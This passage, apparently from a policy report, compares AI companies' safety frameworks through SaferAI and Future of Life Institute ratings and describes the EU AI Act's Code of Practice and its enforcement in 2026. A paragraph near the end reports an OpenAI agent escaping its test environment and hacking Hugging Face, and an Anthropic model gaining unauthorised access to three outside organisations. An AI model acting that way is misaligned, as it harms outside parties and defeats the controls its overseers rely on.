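Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of one dimension, or 8.75% of the overall score, so xAI's 57% contributed five of its 18 points. Anthropic earned less than one point here but made up for it elsewhere. It led xAI by 28% to 5% on risk identification (Future of Life Institute, *Risk Identification*) and by 48% to 23% on governance (Future of Life Institute, *Risk Governance*, 2025). It also scored twice as high as xAI for turning a tolerance into thresholds and safeguards. xAI had therefore stated a limit more clearly than its rivals but said little about how it would stay within it.

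In his 2023 critique, Campos treated setting a risk tolerance as the first step, on which all the others depend. Under SaferAI's weighted average, however, a company with no usable tolerance can still score up to 91% by doing well on everything else.

xAI's conduct that summer also shows how little a good mark for a document can mean. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had committed in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's abilities on cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in the draft. xAI published the final version in August without those thresholds.

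In the current study, every company scores below 25% on setting a tolerance. Four of the five companies were already below that in July 2025, with scores from 3% to 24%, so only xAI's fall needs explaining. Both its framework and the scoring had changed, but the scoring probably matters more. A tolerance must now cover all risks, and xAI defines none for loss of control. For misuse, it gives a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no probability, so it gets nothing on the second and third criteria. Stelling and colleagues don't mention the tolerance when they list the ways xAI's revision lowered its scores. But a severity without a probability should not have earned 75% and 50% under the old wording either. Either the July scorers were generous, or xAI's draft had something closer to a probability that the company later removed.

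The fall lowered xAI's overall score by about four points, but a rise from 5% to 22% on risk identification added about as many. xAI's framework now includes a step-by-step account of how somebody might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best published example of its kind.

### What companies leave out

Companies do worst at looking for dangers they have not already listed. Nine of the twelve score 0% on this, and the other three score at most 10%. Amazon scores 10% because it writes that its red teamers provide "early insights into emerging critical capabilities", but it doesn't commit to any process for finding new kinds of risk. Anthropic scores 0% because its framework doesn't mention open-ended red teaming, even though its researchers described the practice in a 2022 paper. Anthropic may well still do this work, but it has made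 no commitment to it that outsiders could hold it to.

On risk tolerance, no company states the probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI comes fairly close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. The safeguards also lack numerical limits. For example, no company commits to keeping successful jailbreaks below a given percentage. For loss of control, most companies describe research they hope to do, and the median score for safeguards is 6%.

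A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 54%, which suggests that most companies could promise a good deal more. On setting a risk tolerance, Campos's main demand, it would score only 23%, because no one has published a numerical tolerance for it to copy. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt governance practices from banks and airlines immediately, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. They also caution that for 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the leading five. A company with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to write, since it is under less pressure to carry them out.

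Some of the governance gaps are basic. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit. Only Anthropic has a senior executive dedicated to its safety policy, and it is unclear whether that person makes the risky decisions or checks them, two jobs that SaferAI wants companies to separate. OpenAI's board can reverse decisions, and a board committee can review them, but seven companies score 0% on oversight by a board committee. In the frameworks that SaferAI scored, no company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

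### Commitments that became weaker

Because SaferAI keeps the text behind each score, its researchers can compare versions of a framework line by line. Two companies revised theirs during the study. In February 2025, xAI said it would have outsiders test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment and said it "may" notify law enforcement.

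Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. One threshold had been AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate, and the company removed both the doubling and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it may now consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

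OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened their earlier safety commitments. OpenAI dropped its safety drills and a programme for finding new categories of risk. It also added a clause that lets it take competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic had promised to protect ASL-3 models against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but weakened that promise a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which required ASL-3 protections. Internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved in all these cases, but the companies gave up promises that others could have held them to.

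In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause. This was its largest retreat, and SaferAI has not yet scored it. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy of May 2025, which is no longer in force. The effect would probably be small, because the criterion on pausing accounts for only 3.25% of the overall score. Anthropic got half marks on it, so losing all of them would lower its score by 1.6 points, which might be enough to put OpenAI in first place. A drop of 1.6 points seems very small for withdrawing a promise that had been at the centre of Anthropic's policy, and it is another consequence of averaging 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

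### Comparison with the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more topics than SaferAI's ratings. For the July 2025 edition, six independent experts graded companies on topics including current harms and plans for controlling superhuman AI. They used policies, research and news reports, along with private information that companies chose to provide. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D.

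A year later, Anthropic again had the highest grade and led in five of six domains, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that no major company did better than a C+ and that some newer policies make a company's response to danger depend on what its competitors do.

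Both organisations put Anthropic first and OpenAI near the top. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's score sheets as indicators in 2025, so its experts' grades were partly based on SaferAI's judgements. The two organisations disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, because Meta describes specific threat scenarios and Google DeepMind hedges more of its commitments. The institute's experts rated Google DeepMind higher in 2025, as did AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the other raters giving credit for research and for reports on individual models. Meta's one-point lead also means little, because the steps on SaferAI's scale are as large as 25 points.

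Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. They found that the frameworks lacked many of the same elements SaferAI had found missing, including independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

### Whether the ratings change behaviour

In October 2024, Campos hoped that xAI would publish something on risk management within six months, and the company released a draft framework four months later. Meta published a framework the same month, and its score rose from 14% to 22%. But both companies had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, before SaferAI had rated any company, so they might well have published them even without the ratings.

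Stelling and colleagues say research suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Of the four works they cite, three concern corporate reputation and the public shaming of companies in general. The fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria. None tests whether AI companies respond to ratings.

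SaferAI's clearest influence on a company came when its staff helped G42 write its framework, which they later scored and ranked third. They disclose this, but it is an awkward position for a rating organisation, especially as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had endorsed the first ratings on the grounds that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". G42 earned 90% for its risk committee and 90% for its annual external audits, but 7% for setting a risk tolerance, the same as Anthropic.

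## European standards, the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Campos set up SaferAI's ratings as a stopgap until governments assessed AI companies themselves. The European Commission has been able to do this since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. By then SaferAI's staff had spent more than three years helping to write technical standards for the Act and commenting on the Code of Practice.

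### From the law to working rules

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about the scale of GPT-4's training.

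Because the Act leaves open how a company should do this, the Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. They went through four drafts in about ten months, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed the safety chapter alone. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

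Technical standards cover a different part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them in a joint committee, JTC 21, with input from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Hallensleben (2025) says these standards are for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, while the Code is for the models those systems are built on. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard, officials presume that a company following it complies with the law. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI writes that the Code has the same effect, but the Commission describes it only as a way for companies to demonstrate compliance.

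### Campos and the standards bodies

Campos began working on AI standards around the start of 2023, and the OECD profile lists him as a technical expert at both ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC. His comparison of RSPs with ISO 31000 made clear that he considers the existing texts weak, but he thinks they have the right structure. He pointed out in his August 2025 talk that the chemical industry, aviation and nuclear power arrived at the same sequence of steps even though they deal with very different hazards. AI developers would have to adapt those steps rather than invent their own.

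His colleague James Gealy, who joined SaferAI after fifteen years in the space industry, co-leads the project to write a European standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that SaferAI's representatives attended the committee's November 2025 meeting as members of national delegations. That puts them in a better position than most nonprofits, because the national standards bodies make the decisions.

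The draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to those national bodies for comment in May 2026. Providers would have to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but the draft, like ISO 31000, gives no acceptable level. It improves on ISO 31000 in one way, by covering harm to people's health, safety and rights and excluding risks to the company itself. But it is written for AI systems with an intended purpose, so it would not settle how much catastrophic risk a general-purpose model may pose.

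### SaferAI's part in the Act and the Code

In July 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, Campos wrote on the OECD's blog that frontier AI needed "unprecedented safety measures". That October he urged governments not to adopt AI companies' scaling policies as law. A month later, France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, from regulation altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, which opposed the exemption, suggested that the three governments wanted to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The final Act kept duties for these models.

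SaferAI published its own framework in 2025, while the experts were drafting the Code. Papadatos also gave feedback on the drafts, as one of more than 1,400 contributors to a public process. None of this shows that SaferAI changed the text, since both documents borrow from older industries and few people work on the subject. Marta Ziosi, who helped lead the drafting, later wrote the catalogue of open problems in risk management with Papadatos and others. In his talk, Campos praised the finished Code without claiming credit for it.

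### The Code beside SaferAI's framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full chapter, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. The chapter's main steps are close to SaferAI's.

| Step | What SaferAI asks for | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Published lists and open-ended red teaming | Four fixed risks, a structured search for others, and open-ended testing |
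| Estimating risks | Probability in numbers, severity in numbers or words | Probability and severity, both in numbers or words |
| Deciding what is acceptable | A risk tolerance, preferably set by regulators | Measurable tiers of capability set by the company, plus a safety margin |
| Safeguards | A measurable threshold for each, derived from the tolerance | "Appropriate" safeguards that hold up against attack |
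| Outside evaluation | Evaluators who can report without interference | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and access for them after release |
| Responsibility | Risk owners, a chief risk officer, a board committee and internal audit | Much the same roles, as one accepted way to comply |

The Code is strong on finding risks. Every signatory has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, whereas companies previously chose which risks to cover. It also requires open-ended testing, which hardly any company had promised in its own framework. Signatories must also write scenarios of how each harm could come about. Campos thinks the scenarios matter a great deal, because outsiders can't criticise a company's threshold without knowing what it is meant to prevent.

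The Code's requirements on probability fall well short of what Campos wanted. In his talk he described the required estimates as orders of magnitude or ranges, such as a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. But the chapter also allows estimates in words alone, and one of its examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Campos had criticized the word "unlikely" in Anthropic's policy two years earlier.

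The acceptance criteria have a similar weakness, because a company decides where its own risk tiers lie and how wide its safety margin is. The tiers work like SaferAI's key risk indicators, and the company must justify how they keep risk acceptable, both for each danger and overall. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that users get around. Papadatos wants regulators to set explicit thresholds eventually, but concedes that this is hard to do for every risk with present methods.

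Signatories may not go ahead with developing, selling or using a model whose risk is not acceptable. Campos read this as ruling out a provision in Anthropic's policy that let the company apply a temporary fix instead of stopping. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and six months later withdrew its unilateral promise to keep risk acceptable. It therefore appears to have a commitment in Europe that it no longer makes elsewhere, although it defines "acceptable" itself.

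The Code sets goals for safeguards and lets companies choose how to meet them. Security plans must consider insiders as well as outside attackers, and Campos understood the goal as protection against everyone short of a state. He doubted that companies would achieve this by mid-2026. The Code has no equivalent of SaferAI's key control indicators, so a company doesn't have to commit to blocking any particular share of harmful requests.

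Outside evaluators get stronger rights than in any framework SaferAI has scored. After release, a company must normally give some of them free access to its most capable model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it usually can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The section on responsibility, which surprised Campos most, is also close to SaferAI's framework. For example, the executive who monitors risk must not run research or product development.

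Campos named two gaps. The first is that most of the new information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets only summaries. The second is the lack of whistleblower protections. These were in three of the four drafts, he said, but the final chapter mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that one of the biggest companies had lobbied for the cut. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that model providers "obtained important concessions". The AI Office has since opened a confidential reporting tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

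### The case against detailed duties

Companies objected to the burden of the rules. A lobbying paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, called some provisions overly complex and inflexible, and warned that they would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. In 2025, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models. Later that year, Euronews (2025) quoted an industry group that wanted a higher computing threshold for systemic risk.

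Campos partly agrees with the last demand. He noted that the drafting leaders, who had written the chapter for some 5 to 15 providers, had proposed raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, which would greatly reduce the number of models the AI Office must monitor. He also pointed to a provision that spares companies most of the work on a smaller model if they have already shown that a more capable one is safe. These points address start-ups' concerns well, but a company at the frontier still has to bear the full cost of compliance.

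Campos thinks companies should bear this burden because voluntary promises lose out to other work. Under commitments they made to the White House in 2023, AI companies set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities. Campos recalled that when somebody later tested these addresses, almost none of the companies fixed the problems. Company representatives had told him that they gave the Code much higher priority than the Seoul commitments.

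A more serious objection is that the science is immature. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to fundamental rights. The four fixed risks in the final chapter do little to address this complaint. Campos argues that legal duties will speed up the science. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, so he expects the AI Office could ask companies to adopt a good new method within 8 to 12 months. He believes companies have neglected risk estimates because publishing them would be bad for public relations. SaferAI researches risk estimates itself, so it would benefit from this arrangement. The wide disagreements in its own cyber study suggest that requiring risk estimates won't soon make them reliable.

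### Enforcement in late 2026

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, but not the duties for general-purpose models. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were not ready (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models, but has to wait until August 2027 for models already on the market before the duties began (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

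The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Papadatos doubted that this would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Staffing also limits enforcement. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and the leaders of the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

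Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

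Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such testing because it exempts research. Papadatos had warned of this gap in July 2025, saying that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market, although models used inside a company are a major source of loss-of-control risk. The Code's signatories also promise to manage risk during development, but the Code is only a means of complying with the Act and can't extend it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

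Campos guessed in August 2025 that companies would have to fulfil about three quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the full risk reports are confidential.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and penalises those that break their own. It gives companies more freedom over what to promise than the EU rules do, so a company can write a vague framework that is harder to break. In the EU, the AI Office can challenge the framework itself.

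Campos has also supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that should be banned everywhere. Regulators could impose such bans without setting a figure for tolerable risk, but they would still have to decide how close a model may come to a banned use or behaviour. Five weeks before the deadline, Uuk reported that Brussels was considering a global deal on AI now that the American midterm elections were over.
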